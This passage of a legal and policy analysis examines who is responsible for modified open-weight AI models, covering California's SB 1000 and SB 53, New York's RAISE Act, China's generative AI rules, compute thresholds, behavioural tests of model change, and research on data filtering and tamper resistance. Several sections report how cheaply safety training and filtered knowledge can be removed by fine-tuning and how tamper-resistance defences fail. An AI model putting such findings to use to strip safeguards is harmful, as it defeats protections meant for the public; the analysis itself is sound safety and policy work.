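WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people record and preserve video evidence, wrote to Becker in August to support termination. It found Kühn's analysis persuasive, but argued on grounds of effectiveness that a provider's disclosures protect nobody once a licensee has removed them, and that viewers learn the marks are unreliable when only some AI content is marked. WITNESS called termination the only tool that could stop such a licensee.

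This is a good reason to have a rule for licensees, but termination is less effective than the argument implies. The copy still works after the licence ends, and somebody who ignores the Act may also ignore a letter from the licensor. A direct legal duty on the licensee, enforced by a public authority, would serve the same purpose without depending on the wording of the licence. The legislature eventually chose something close to that.

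### What SB 1000 requires

SB 1000 became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately. *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the new licensing rules as replacing revocation with a process of notice, remediation and reporting. The revocation duty had been in force for about eight weeks.

The bill also removed the threshold of a million users. A covered provider is now anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. The old definition covered perhaps a dozen companies, according to the August commentary. The new one plausibly includes a hobbyist who fine-tunes an image model and posts the result. To make compliance more manageable, the Act now lets providers direct users to someone else's verification tool and requires disclosures only as far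 as they are technically feasible. For open weights, what is feasible depends partly on whether disclosures survive changes to the model.

The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, sets out the licensing process. When a provider grants a licence, it must tell the licensee about the licensee's obligations under the Act. For a public download, a notice in the licence file or on the model's page would presumably be enough. If the provider later learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to do one of two things:

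- It can end the licensee's authorisation to use the system.
- It can notify the licensee of the breach, and warn that it must report continued non-compliance to the Attorney General.

A licensee that receives this notice must bring the system back into compliance or stop using it and offering it to others, including any copies or modified versions. Within 96 hours, it must tell the provider which it has done. If the licensee doesn't respond, or says it has done neither, the provider must report it to the Attorney General, though the Act sets no deadline for that report.

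Suppose a developer learns at nine on a Monday morning that a company has stripped the disclosures from the developer's image model. The developer must send the notice by nine on Thursday. If it uses all of that time, the company must reply by nine the following Monday. A developer that published under Apache 2.0 can comply without changing the licence, which answers the coalition's main objection. It must still do more than under the EU approach the coalition preferred, because general documentation does not replace a notice to the company or a report to the state.

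Under the Act, the duty to fix the system or stop using it applies to a licensee that "receives a notice", but not to one whose authorisation the provider simply ends. Earlier versions required a licensee to stop using the system after termination, but the enacted text does not. A provider that wants the state's help should therefore send a notice even if its licence allows termination. Otherwise it may have to enforce the termination itself, under copyright or contract law.

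The Act does not define "identifiable". A company that announces its modified model under its own name is identifiable, and someone who posts a file anonymously on a forum is not. A username on a download site is harder to classify. A message from the developer might be enough to deliver a notice, but perhaps only the site knows who the user is. Since the Act does not require the provider to "monitor, investigate, or otherwise inquire", the better reading is that a licensee is identifiable only if the provider can identify them from information it already has. A cautious developer would send the message anyway. If the user ignored it, the developer could report the username to the Attorney General, who may have the legal means to find the user.

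Developers have no duty to monitor for altered versions of their models. This spares them an impossible task, but it also gives them little reason to look. A developer that does search may acquire duties towards the licensees it finds, which it can avoid by never searching. This incentive to avoid knowledge is weaker than the incentive SB 1047's shutdown duty gave developers to give up control.

### One altered model and four parties

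Suppose a developer publishes an image model under Apache 2.0 in February 2027, with software that adds the required disclosures. An anonymous user removes that software, fine-tunes the weights and posts the altered model on a download site under an invented name. A host then offers it to paying customers in California. The user, the site and the host each have some power over what happens next, but the Act gives them quite different duties.

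| Party | What it must do | Where its duty ends or becomes unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Include disclosures in its own release, provide or link to a verification tool, and tell licensees about their obligations | It need not look for altered copies, and probably need not pursue a user it cannot identify |
| Anonymous user | Comply as a covered provider, since the altered system is publicly accessible | The state must find the user before it can collect a penalty |
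| Download site | Not knowingly offer the altered model | It probably need not test the file before it has reason to know |
| Host | Add disclosures to the images, if it counts as a covered provider | It may argue that it runs the system but did not produce it |

The host can fix the problem most easily, because every image passes through its machines and it can add a disclosure before sending the file to the customer. Its duty is nevertheless the least certain. It is not a "hosting platform", because it offers no downloads, and the process for licensees does not apply to it, because someone else made the modification. The Act therefore covers the host only if it "otherwise produces" a generative AI system. A company that puts the weights behind its own website, with its own interface and settings, arguably does. A cloud business that lists thousands of other people's models in a catalogue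 has a better argument that it does not. Courts should probably read the phrase broadly, since the Act would otherwise exempt the party that can comply most easily.

A download site may not know whether the rule covers a file that contains only weights. The software around a model often writes the disclosure after the model has generated the image. In those cases the weights alone add no disclosure, even if nobody has tampered with them. If the Act treats such a file as a complete system, sites would have to remove many ordinary releases from January 2027. If it does not, the anonymous user could avoid the rule by leaving out the surrounding software. The definition of a hosting platform mentions weights, which favours the stricter reading, but the prohibition refers only to a "GenAI system".

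The Act also does not require a developer that learns of the altered model to tell the download site. If a customer reports the model, the developer knows where the file is and what is wrong with it. Emailing this to the site would give it the knowledge that triggers its duty to remove the file. Sending the email would take almost no effort, and a rule requiring it would work even when nobody can identify the user. Copies that other people had already downloaded would remain, including the host's.

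### How licence limits fare in practice

California's process relies on the state because licensors have limited success enforcing their terms on their own. Meta's Llama licences prohibit military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an early Llama model for military purposes. Meta said any such use was unauthorised. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use as evidence that licence terms are often hard to enforce, and conclude that access to the weights matters more than legal restrictions.

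The episode shows that a license restriction has no effect unless the licensor learns of the breach, knows who is responsible, and can turn to a court with authority over them. This breach became public only because the researchers had published papers about their work, and Meta had no realistic prospect of a court order that would bind a Chinese military institute.

The legal basis of a licensor's claim can also be uncertain. Licensors normally rely on copyright, but it is unclear whether copyright protects weights, since a training process produces them rather than a person. Without copyright, a licensor would have to rely on contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. Someone who got the weights from an anonymous repost might never have seen the terms.

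However, one alleged breach by a foreign military is poor evidence of how licences affect everyone else. A large company with assets, customers and a legal department has good reason to obey terms that a court might enforce. Such companies also tend to tell customers or investors which models they use. Licence limits are therefore likely to work best on businesses that were not planning to do much harm, and worst on the people whose misuse most worries legislators. They can still be useful for a rule like California's, which needs ordinary companies to cooperate to make most AI content identifiable.

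### China's rules for service providers

In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 22 defines a provider as an organisation or individual that offers such a service, including through an API. Article 2 excludes companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

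Training the model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to make someone a provider. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, is the provider of its own chatbot. Another company that downloads those weights and runs a chatbot for the Chinese public is the provider of that chatbot. The Measures do not expressly address a developer that publishes weights but offers no service. Such a developer would probably not be a provider under the definition in Article 22, although other Chinese laws might apply to it.

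Article 9 makes the provider responsible for the output as a producer of online content. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. The provider must also act against users who use the service to break the law, for example by restricting or ending their access. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people.

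These duties suit a host that holds the weights, since it can filter the output, suspend users and retrain the model. They are harder to meet for a company whose chatbot sends every request to another firm's API. That company is also a provider, because it offers the service to the public, but it can only filter what comes back or ask the other firm to fix the model. The rules settle a question that California leaves open, because they hold a host responsible even when someone else produced the system.

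The Measures are less useful for risks that do not arise from a public service. A criminal who runs downloaded weights on a private machine offers no service to the public, so there is no provider to regulate. Özcan and colleagues observe that the Measures apply to both open and closed models but focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights more than on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour.

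China has since given app stores a role too. Its rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, require service providers to attach visible and hidden labels. App stores must ask whether an app offers AI generation and, if it does, check its labelling materials before listing it. This resembles California's duty on download sites, but it covers finished apps rather than weights, and the store must ask before distributing the app. The rules also forbid anyone to remove labels maliciously or to supply tools for doing so. California dropped a similar ban from AB 853.

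## How much change makes a model someone else's

A law that moves responsibility to whoever modifies a model needs a way to measure the modification. The European Commission measures the computing used and sets its threshold at a third of what the original training used. California's SB 1047 would have combined computing with cost. A regulator could instead compare how the original and modified models behave. These measures can give different results for the same model. Removing a model's safety training, for example, takes very little computing but greatly changes what the model will do. A long and expensive training run might only make it better at one job.

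### How California and New York count computing

In September 2025, a year after the veto of SB 1047, California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a narrower law that requires developers of the largest models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. The law, archived online as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That total includes compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

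New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), which takes effect in January 2027, uses almost the same words.

Suppose a small company downloads an open-weight model that took 2×10^26 FLOP to train and fine-tunes it with 10^22 FLOP. The result is a frontier model, because the compute count includes the original training run. It is less clear that the company is a "frontier developer", the party with duties under both laws. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing on it to meet the threshold.

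Read literally, the definition depends on the company's own computing, so this company is not a frontier developer. A lawyer could argue the opposite, because the definition refers to the section on how to count computing, which includes the original run. But then almost everyone who fine-tuned a frontier model would be a frontier developer, and the words about what the person has used would matter only for unfinished training runs. SB 53 also directs a state department to keep the definition aimed at developers "who are themselves at the frontier", and a company that did 0.005 per cent of the training hardly fits that description.

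The narrow reading leaves a gap, however, if two companies pass the threshold only between them:

| Original training (FLOP) | Modifier's training (FLOP) | If only the modifier's own computing counts | If the original run counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10^26 | 10^22 | The modifier is not a frontier developer, but the original developer is | Both are frontier developers |
| 9×10^25 | 2×10^25 | Nobody is a frontier developer, although the final model is a frontier model | The modifier is a frontier developer |
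| 5×10^25 | 1.5×10^26 | The modifier is a frontier developer | The modifier is a frontier developer |

The duties a small company might face are modest. Before offering the model to others, a frontier developer must publish a report that gives its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. It must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The more demanding duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's attorney general can seek penalties only from these large developers.

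### What officials and commentators say

Before the legislature passed SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described a frontier developer as someone who trains or plans to train a frontier model and "has access to the level of compute required". This description supports looking at the modifier's own resources, but a cloud company with large data centres would have that access even if it spent only an afternoon fine-tuning someone else's frontier model. Under the enacted text, the company must have used that much compute or intend to use it.

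Curl (2025), a law student who advises New Mexico's attorney general, takes the broader view in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*. Curl asks whether a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model must count the computing used to train the original, and answers that the statute "seems to say yes". Airbnb makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Curl suggests that if Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer. That would also require the computing used to train the Qwen model to be near or above the threshold, and Alibaba has not disclosed the figure. Curl does not discuss the statute's wording about what the person has used, which is Airbnb's best defence.

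Several other commentators, including the law firm Davis Polk and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, also describe the count as cumulative. But they are describing which models the laws cover, and a model can be covered without every company that fine-tunes it becoming a frontier developer. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) more cautiously advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to assess whether they fall within the law, which is sensible while the question is open.

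Curl worries about the narrow reading too, because companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, could build on open weights and offer models near the frontier with little oversight. Curl therefore proposes counting all the computing but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would cover Google but not Airbnb, and would close the gap in the table's second row if the modifier was an AI company. But somebody would have to decide when a bank or retailer with a large machine-learning team has such a business.

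Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the definition, although Curl writes that the department can update it. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how complicated the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

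### Cost, and models that learn from other models

The original RAISE Act of December 2025 also had a cost test. According to Cooley, it covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million in computing, but the amendments of March 2026 removed the dollar figure. A company can easily read its costs from its bills, but the same training gets cheaper every year, so a fixed dollar threshold allows larger modifications as prices fall. A cost test is therefore mostly a less stable version of the computing test, though it can still help exempt small companies, which was its purpose in SB 1047.

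The amendments also removed a rule on distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The original Act treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, however little computing its training took. The bill text from the New York State Senate defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A regulator applying that definition would have had to compare what the two models could do as well as measure the computing used.

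Without that rule, someone could distil a teacher that took 5×10^26 FLOP to train into a student that took 10^25, and neither state's definition clearly counts the teacher's training. Curl suggests that California may need to count it, since a student can rival its teacher with a fraction of the computing, but concedes that this would blur the line between models and be hard to trace. Responsibility is easier to assign. Whoever trains the student chooses the teacher and the training data and is the first able to test the result, so the student should be that person's model even if the law also counts the teacher's computing.

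### What a small amount of training can change

The strongest objection to using computing to measure how much a model has changed is that safety training is so cheap to undo. Undoing a Llama 2 model's safety training cost $200, which buys 2×10^20 FLOP at the price implied by SB 1047's thresholds. The lowest threshold in the Commission's guidelines, a third of 10^23 FLOP, is about 170 times higher, and no plausible price would close that gap.

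The amount of data can be just as small. The California Assembly committee estimates that about 200,000 tokens can begin to change a model's behaviour, while the one-third threshold for a model trained on 13 trillion tokens is more than 20 million times higher.

Adding a dangerous ability to a model seems to be harder than removing its safeguards. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as a hostile user might, the model still did not reach the company's "High" threshold, and Pacchiardi and colleagues write that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. The amount of computing used to modify a model is therefore a fair measure of how much ability was added, but a poor measure of how many safeguards were removed.

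### Comparing the models' behaviour

In a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring behaviour as one factor in deciding whether a modified model is new. They exclude changes that leave the model itself alone, such as storing it in another file format, writing better prompts or connecting it to tools. For all other changes, they offer two direct measures and an indirect one that takes fewer resources.

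The preferred direct measure compares the two models' capability profiles. An evaluator gives both models tests whose questions have been rated for difficulty, and estimates each model's level in four cognitive domains from how often it succeeds at each difficulty. The evaluator then adds up the sizes of the differences in the four domains, counting gains and losses alike. If the original scores 5, 4, 3 and 4, and the modified version scores 5, 4, 4 and 2, the distance is 0 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If the distance exceeds a threshold set by the regulator, the modified version counts as new, or at least meets one of the conditions for being new.

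The study uses this sum partly because it handles successive modifications well. If one company raises a capability by one level and the next raises it by another, the final model is two levels from the original, so small steps in the same direction add up. This would help with the case of the two companies that each add 30 per cent to a model's computing, which the Commission's guidelines do not address. Steps in opposite directions cancel out, so if the second company undid the first company's change, the distance from the original would return to zero, even though the total computing had risen twice.

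The other direct measure compares the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses a statistic called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probability agreement:

1. For each question, the evaluator records the probability that each model gives to every option, multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement.
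2. The evaluator works out how much two unrelated models would agree if they were as accurate as these two.
3. CAPA is the observed agreement minus this expected agreement, divided by one minus the expected agreement. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than between two unrelated models.

Suppose both models give the correct answer an average probability of 80 per cent on questions with four options. Two unrelated models of that quality would be expected to agree at a rate of about 0.65. If the observed agreement is 0.90, CAPA is about 0.71. The adjustment matters because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right.

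The two measures can give different results. A modified model might get different questions right while keeping the same overall level, which changes its answers but not its profile. Its profile might change more than its answers if it answers every easy question as before but now succeeds at much harder ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles for general-purpose models because profiles capture broad changes and depend less on the choice of questions. They think comparing answers is better for detecting a change in one narrow field.

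The study's preferred measure has a serious weakness for safety, which the study partly acknowledges. A model's propensities (what it tends to do) may change, and its risks with them, while its capabilities stay the same. A model stripped of its refusals for $200 could have almost the same capability profile as the original. The study suggests adding a propensity profile but leaves that to future work. Until someone develops one, the measure could miss this kind of cheap modification, which is the best reason to measure behaviour at all.

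Testing every modified model would be slow, so the study also considers predicting the change in behaviour from proxies such as computing, cost, and the amount and variety of data. It sets out an experiment for each method of modification:

1. Choose the quantities that describe the method.
2. Design experiments that vary those quantities systematically.
3. Apply them to a set of models.
4. Measure how far each model's capability profile moves.
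5. If the quantities predict the movement well enough, set a threshold for them that matches the threshold for profiles.

The study's example is quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits so that a model needs less memory. Researchers would compress three older models, GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and measure how each profile changed. The example also shows a limit of using computing to measure how much a model has changed. Strong compression can make a model noticeably worse, but quantisation involves no training, so the study does not treat computing or data as a useful measure of it.

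Pacchiardi and colleagues describe this experiment but did not run it, so they do not show that any proxy works. They say a threshold found for one fine-tuning method may not suit another, because some methods achieve the same result with much less computing. They set no threshold for behaviour, which they regard as a policy choice. They expect direct testing to be moderately burdensome, and they doubt that anyone will soon be able to guarantee in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model.

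### Testing the original and the modified model together

Hacker and Holweg propose combining a computing threshold with a review of consequences. A modification could count as substantial either because it used a lot of computing or because the review found that it introduced or increased a risk. To find such risks, they recommend an engineering method called failure mode and effects analysis, in which a company lists the ways a product could fail and ranks them by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect. Removing a model's safety training would very likely count as substantial under this review, even if it used little computing.

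They also divide the testing between the developer and the modifier. The developer would test the base model under general conditions with standard benchmarks and publish the results. The modifier would test its own version in the setting where people will use it. In one of their examples, a fine-tuned model generates a false claim that a law professor committed a crime, because the fine-tuning data included several news reports of similar accusations at the same organisation. If the base model did not generate such a claim in response to the same questions, the fine-tuning would be the likely cause.

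Open weights make it easier to compare a modified model with its base, because the base model stays available to anyone who kept a copy, while a developer can retire a hosted version. But they make it harder for developers and modifiers to cooperate, because a developer cannot arrange joint tests with modifiers it doesn't know about. Hacker and Holweg propose a database of models and modifications, which would help with companies willing to register.

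Standard tests of the base model could also clear a developer too easily. Suppose a model refuses to help with a weapon until someone removes its refusals, and then gives expert help. Comparing the two versions would correctly show that the modifier changed the model's behaviour, but the ability may have come from the developer. The developer's half of the testing therefore needs to include hostile fine-tuning.

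Hacker and Holweg want the same test to decide who is a new provider under the AI Act and who is a new manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, so that no company is one without being the other. A shared test would also make a badly placed threshold more harmful. If the one-third rule decided both questions, a company that used little compute to remove a model's safeguards and then sold the result might escape both roles.

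### The case for counting computing anyway

Measuring the computing used to modify a model has practical advantages over testing its behaviour. A company can estimate its computing use before it starts, so it knows whether it will take on a provider's duties. A behavioural test can be run only once the model exists, and the result may depend on which questions the tester chooses. Most people who fine-tune models use far less than a third of the original computing, so with the threshold they don't need an expensive evaluation to show that those duties don't apply to them.

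Computing is not always as easy to verify as people usually claim. A modifier knows how much computing it used, and an auditor could check that figure against cloud bills or machine logs. But the original developer's figure may be secret, as Alibaba's was for Qwen, and then neither the modifier nor the regulator can calculate the ratio between the two. A test based only on the modifier's own computing, like the narrow reading of SB 53, avoids this problem but ignores how much the modifier inherited.

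The California Assembly committee expected dangerous models to need less computing as training became more efficient, and noted that computing might not remain the best proxy for catastrophic risk. Doing a very large share of the training, measured by computing, should probably be enough on its own to make a modifier responsible for the resulting model. A modifier that does less should still become responsible if it knowingly removes safeguards or trains the model for a dangerous task. That condition would exempt ordinary fine-tuning, and a regulator could usually check it by examining the training data and briefly testing whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

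### Composer 2

In March 2026 Cursor confirmed that it had built its coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Users had spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the computing used to make the final model went into the base. In VentureBeat's report of the same statement, the rest went into Cursor's continued training.

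On those figures, Cursor used three times as much computing as the original training, or nine times the one-third threshold. Robinson had a reason to emphasise Cursor's contribution, since users were complaining that the company had not disclosed Kimi's. But the estimate could be far off without changing the result, because Cursor's computing would fall to the threshold only if the base accounted for three quarters of the total instead of one quarter.

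If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model and Cursor supplies it in the EU, Cursor is its provider under the Commission's test. In July 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to reach the test's threshold. Eight months later Cursor, whose main product is a coding tool, said it had far exceeded that threshold.

A behavioural test might give a different answer. Cursor trained Composer 2 for programming, and Pacchiardi and colleagues write that comparing profiles is unsuitable for detecting a model that has only improved at a few specific tasks. If Composer 2 is much better than Kimi K2.5 at coding but similar at everything else, its profile might not differ enough for it to count as new. It would be odd to conclude that a company that did three quarters of the training had not made a new model, which is a good reason to keep the amount of computing as one of the tests.

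The position under SB 53 is less certain because Robinson gave a ratio, not a total. If Kimi K2.5 took no more than 2.5×10^25 FLOP, Composer 2 took no more than 10^26 and is not a frontier model. If Kimi K2.5 took more than about 3.3×10^25 FLOP, Cursor's own share exceeded 10^26, and Cursor is a frontier developer on either reading of the law. The disagreement about whose computing counts would matter only if Kimi K2.5's total fell between those two figures.

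*SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. Under both state laws, affiliates' revenue counts toward whether a frontier developer is "large", so if Cursor is a frontier developer, it is now almost certainly a large one. Neither law expressly counts affiliates' computing. A corporate group could therefore have one subsidiary train a model to just below the computing threshold and another finish it. However, a court might treat the two as a single developer if the group had planned the whole run.

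Although Cursor did most of the training for Composer 2, its use of a Chinese base model still raised political concerns. Two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated how Chinese models had spread through American companies, and Cursor told them it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. The committees were concerned about where the base model came from, which further training doesn't change. A law about foreign technology might reasonably treat Composer 2 as partly Moonshot's model, even while a law about safety testing treats it as Cursor's.

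The Japanese company Rakuten built Rakuten AI 3.0 on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. To tell whether Rakuten became the model's provider under the one-third test, an outsider would need to know how its training compared with DeepSeek's. If Rakuten updated all the weights, it would have had to use more than a third as much data as DeepSeek did to cross the threshold. Adapting a model to a new language or market can take much less, so a company can sell a model under its own name without becoming its provider.

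### Models with several parents

Some modifiers combine models instead of training one further. The simplest way to merge two fine-tuned versions of the same base model is to average their weights, which takes almost no computation. Someone who did this would never reach the one-third threshold, whichever of the two models counted as the original, even if the merged model behaved unlike either.

SB 53 refers to "a preceding foundation model" and does not explain how to count inherited computing when there are two. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6×10^25 FLOP, two companies each fine-tune it with a further 10^25, and someone merges the two versions. Counting the shared base once gives 8×10^25 FLOP, which is below the SB 53 threshold. Adding the parents' totals gives 1.4×10^26, which is above it. The lower figure is the sensible one because the base was trained only once.

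Comparing behaviour works better for merged models, because an evaluator can measure how far the merged model is from each parent. If it is close to one of them, it is reasonable to treat it as a version of that parent. If it is far from both, the person who merged them has made something new. Evaluators could also run the same tests on the merged model and both parents. If only the merged model failed, the merger would be the likely cause. The person who merged the models could have tested the result before publishing it, which the companies that trained the parents could not have done without knowing about it.

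## Which technical means of control survive release

The four views differ partly over what anyone can still do about a copy on somebody else's machine. A developer has power over that copy if it can limit, change or stop what the copy does. Recognising the copy, or working out which model it came from, does not give the developer that power. Casper and colleagues reviewed techniques for managing open-weight models and found no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies. The closest a developer can come is to build a safeguard into the weights before release. Every copy then carries the safeguard, but the developer cannot strengthen it later, and people who hold copies can try to train it away.

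### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse requests that it could still answer, which helps explain why it is so easy to undo. Filtering happens earlier, when the developer removes documents about a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model learns little about it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they filtered the data with a program that searched for terms associated with biological threats and removed about 8 per cent of the main training documents. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered ones on questions about weapons-related biology, and no better than chance on one type of test. Their general abilities did not suffer.

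The researchers then trained the filtered models further on the missing subject. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the safeguards added after training. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model for an honest purpose is therefore unlikely to remove the protection by accident.

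Filtering failed when a question came with a passage containing the answer, because the filtered models used the passage well. Adding a second safeguard helped, but nothing the researchers tried withstood both further training and supplied information. They point out that a person who can find such a passage may not need the model, so this failure matters most when the model can do something useful with the passage that the person could not.

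### What 10,000 steps cost

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing for a run of ten thousand training steps costs about $50, if the person already has suitable data. They treat 300 million tokens as enough to restore the lost knowledge, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present it as an amount the models resisted. Even if the true cost were several times higher, an individual could afford it.

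Like the removal of refusals, this would fall far below the European Commission's one-third threshold. For these models, the threshold is about 600 times the amount of data the researchers used.

The harder part of fine-tuning a model may be getting the data and knowing how to use it. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that suitable data may not always be available and that some people lack the skill to fine-tune a language model. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle the data is.

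Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering on protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in text. These models help with drug design but might also help someone design a dangerous virus, and developers usually publish their weights. The researchers trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36 per cent as much as unfiltered models at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much for other proteins. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, and performance on some other viral families barely changed. Restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80 in computing, even for the largest model.

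Filtering can be more precise if it removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. On medical text, their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents was equivalent to using about 1/30 of the computing. Undoing the token filter took 13 times as many training tokens as undoing a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to make a finished model forget a subject. Undoing the document filter took only 1.5 times as many as undoing unlearning.

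Researchers disagree about whether filtering protects larger models better. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less further training to undo the filter, as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. The results may differ partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. Both studies used models far smaller than the leading open-weight ones, so the cost of undoing a filter at that scale is still a guess. If a model 100 times the size of O'Brien's needed the same number of tokens, the cost would be about $5,000, which would deter a curious teenager but not an organised group.

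Listing the data a filter removed also cannot prove that the filter's effect will last. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues mathematically that complete filtering makes a model independent of the excluded data but does not determine how quickly the model would learn that material later. Its experiments slowed a model's later learning without excluding any more data or changing how the model behaved at release. Developers therefore have to test durability on the finished weights.

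Filtering has also had varied results in practice. According to Casper and colleagues, one attempt at filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective. They conclude that filtering works best for whole fields of science and less well for narrow topics or tendencies such as toxicity. It may work poorly for hacking, since defending computers requires much of the same knowledge as attacking them.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) address a related problem with filtering, which also takes knowledge away from vaccine researchers and other legitimate users. They trained models of up to 5 billion parameters so that knowledge of sensitive subjects, such as virology and cybersecurity, collected in separate modules. A developer could delete a module from the version it publishes and keep the full version for trusted users. The reduced models resisted further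 training about as well as filtered ones, but the test used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect more training to restore some of the ability. The method lets a developer choose more precisely what to publish, but gives it no additional control after release.

### Training a finished model to resist changes

Developers have to filter training data before the main training run, so one that discovers a danger late would have to start again. Many researchers have instead tried to protect finished models by training them further, so that later harmful training either fails or leaves the model useless.

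Defences against harmful training have performed poorly in tests. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) applied six of these defences to four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and continued harmful training for longer than most evaluations do. In all 72 runs, the protected model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. For one Llama model under the most aggressive training, the protected versions finished within 0.013 of the unprotected one. The partial successes were one defence that kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and several other runs in which the model became more harmful only as it became less capable. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, and every one lost its safeguards in at least one test.

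These findings help explain a discrepancy that Casper and colleagues noticed. Inventors of defences often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but in tests by outsiders the best have lasted only several hundred steps. The inventor chooses which attack to test, while a real attacker sees the released weights first and can train for longer. A court or regulator should therefore give little weight to a developer's own durability figure unless someone independent has tried to break the defence.

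Durable safeguards would strengthen the case for making developers answer for derivatives, because nearly every derivative would keep the limits the developer had set. Current safeguards justify holding developers responsible for less. Filtering is a small burden, since O'Brien's two-stage filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. Under Judge Hand's formula, a developer would therefore need a good reason to skip it for a subject such as biological weapons. But a victim would still have to show that filtering would have prevented the harm, and an obstacle that $50 could overcome might not have stopped the person responsible.

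### Testing whether one model descends from another

A developer can use tracing to identify models derived from its own, but not to control them. Tracing is possible because models trained separately start from different random weights, so their finished weights would match only by coincidence. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a derivative stays close to the original.

A statistical test measures how similar two models are and calculates the probability that two independently trained models would be that similar by chance. If the probability is below a chosen limit, the tester concludes that the models are related. The limit sets the rate of false matches. A stricter limit produces fewer of them but misses more real descendants.

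Even a test with a low error rate can produce many false matches when it is run on a whole download site. Suppose that 1,000 of the 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face descend from one developer's model. A test that finds 90 per cent of descendants, and wrongly matches one unrelated model in 1,000, would report 900 real descendants and about 199 false ones, so nearly a fifth of the matches would be wrong. That would be accurate enough for studying how models spread or choosing which uploads to examine, but not for fining people automatically.

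According to Casper and colleagues, comparing two models takes few resources, but mapping all the models on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons with current methods, and users may upload thousands more models each day. The tests also work poorly in the cases that are hardest for the law. Most assume that a model has a single parent, so they cannot measure how much each parent contributed to a merged model. They generally compare models with the same architecture, which excludes many distilled models, although a newer method that needs only a model's outputs may help.

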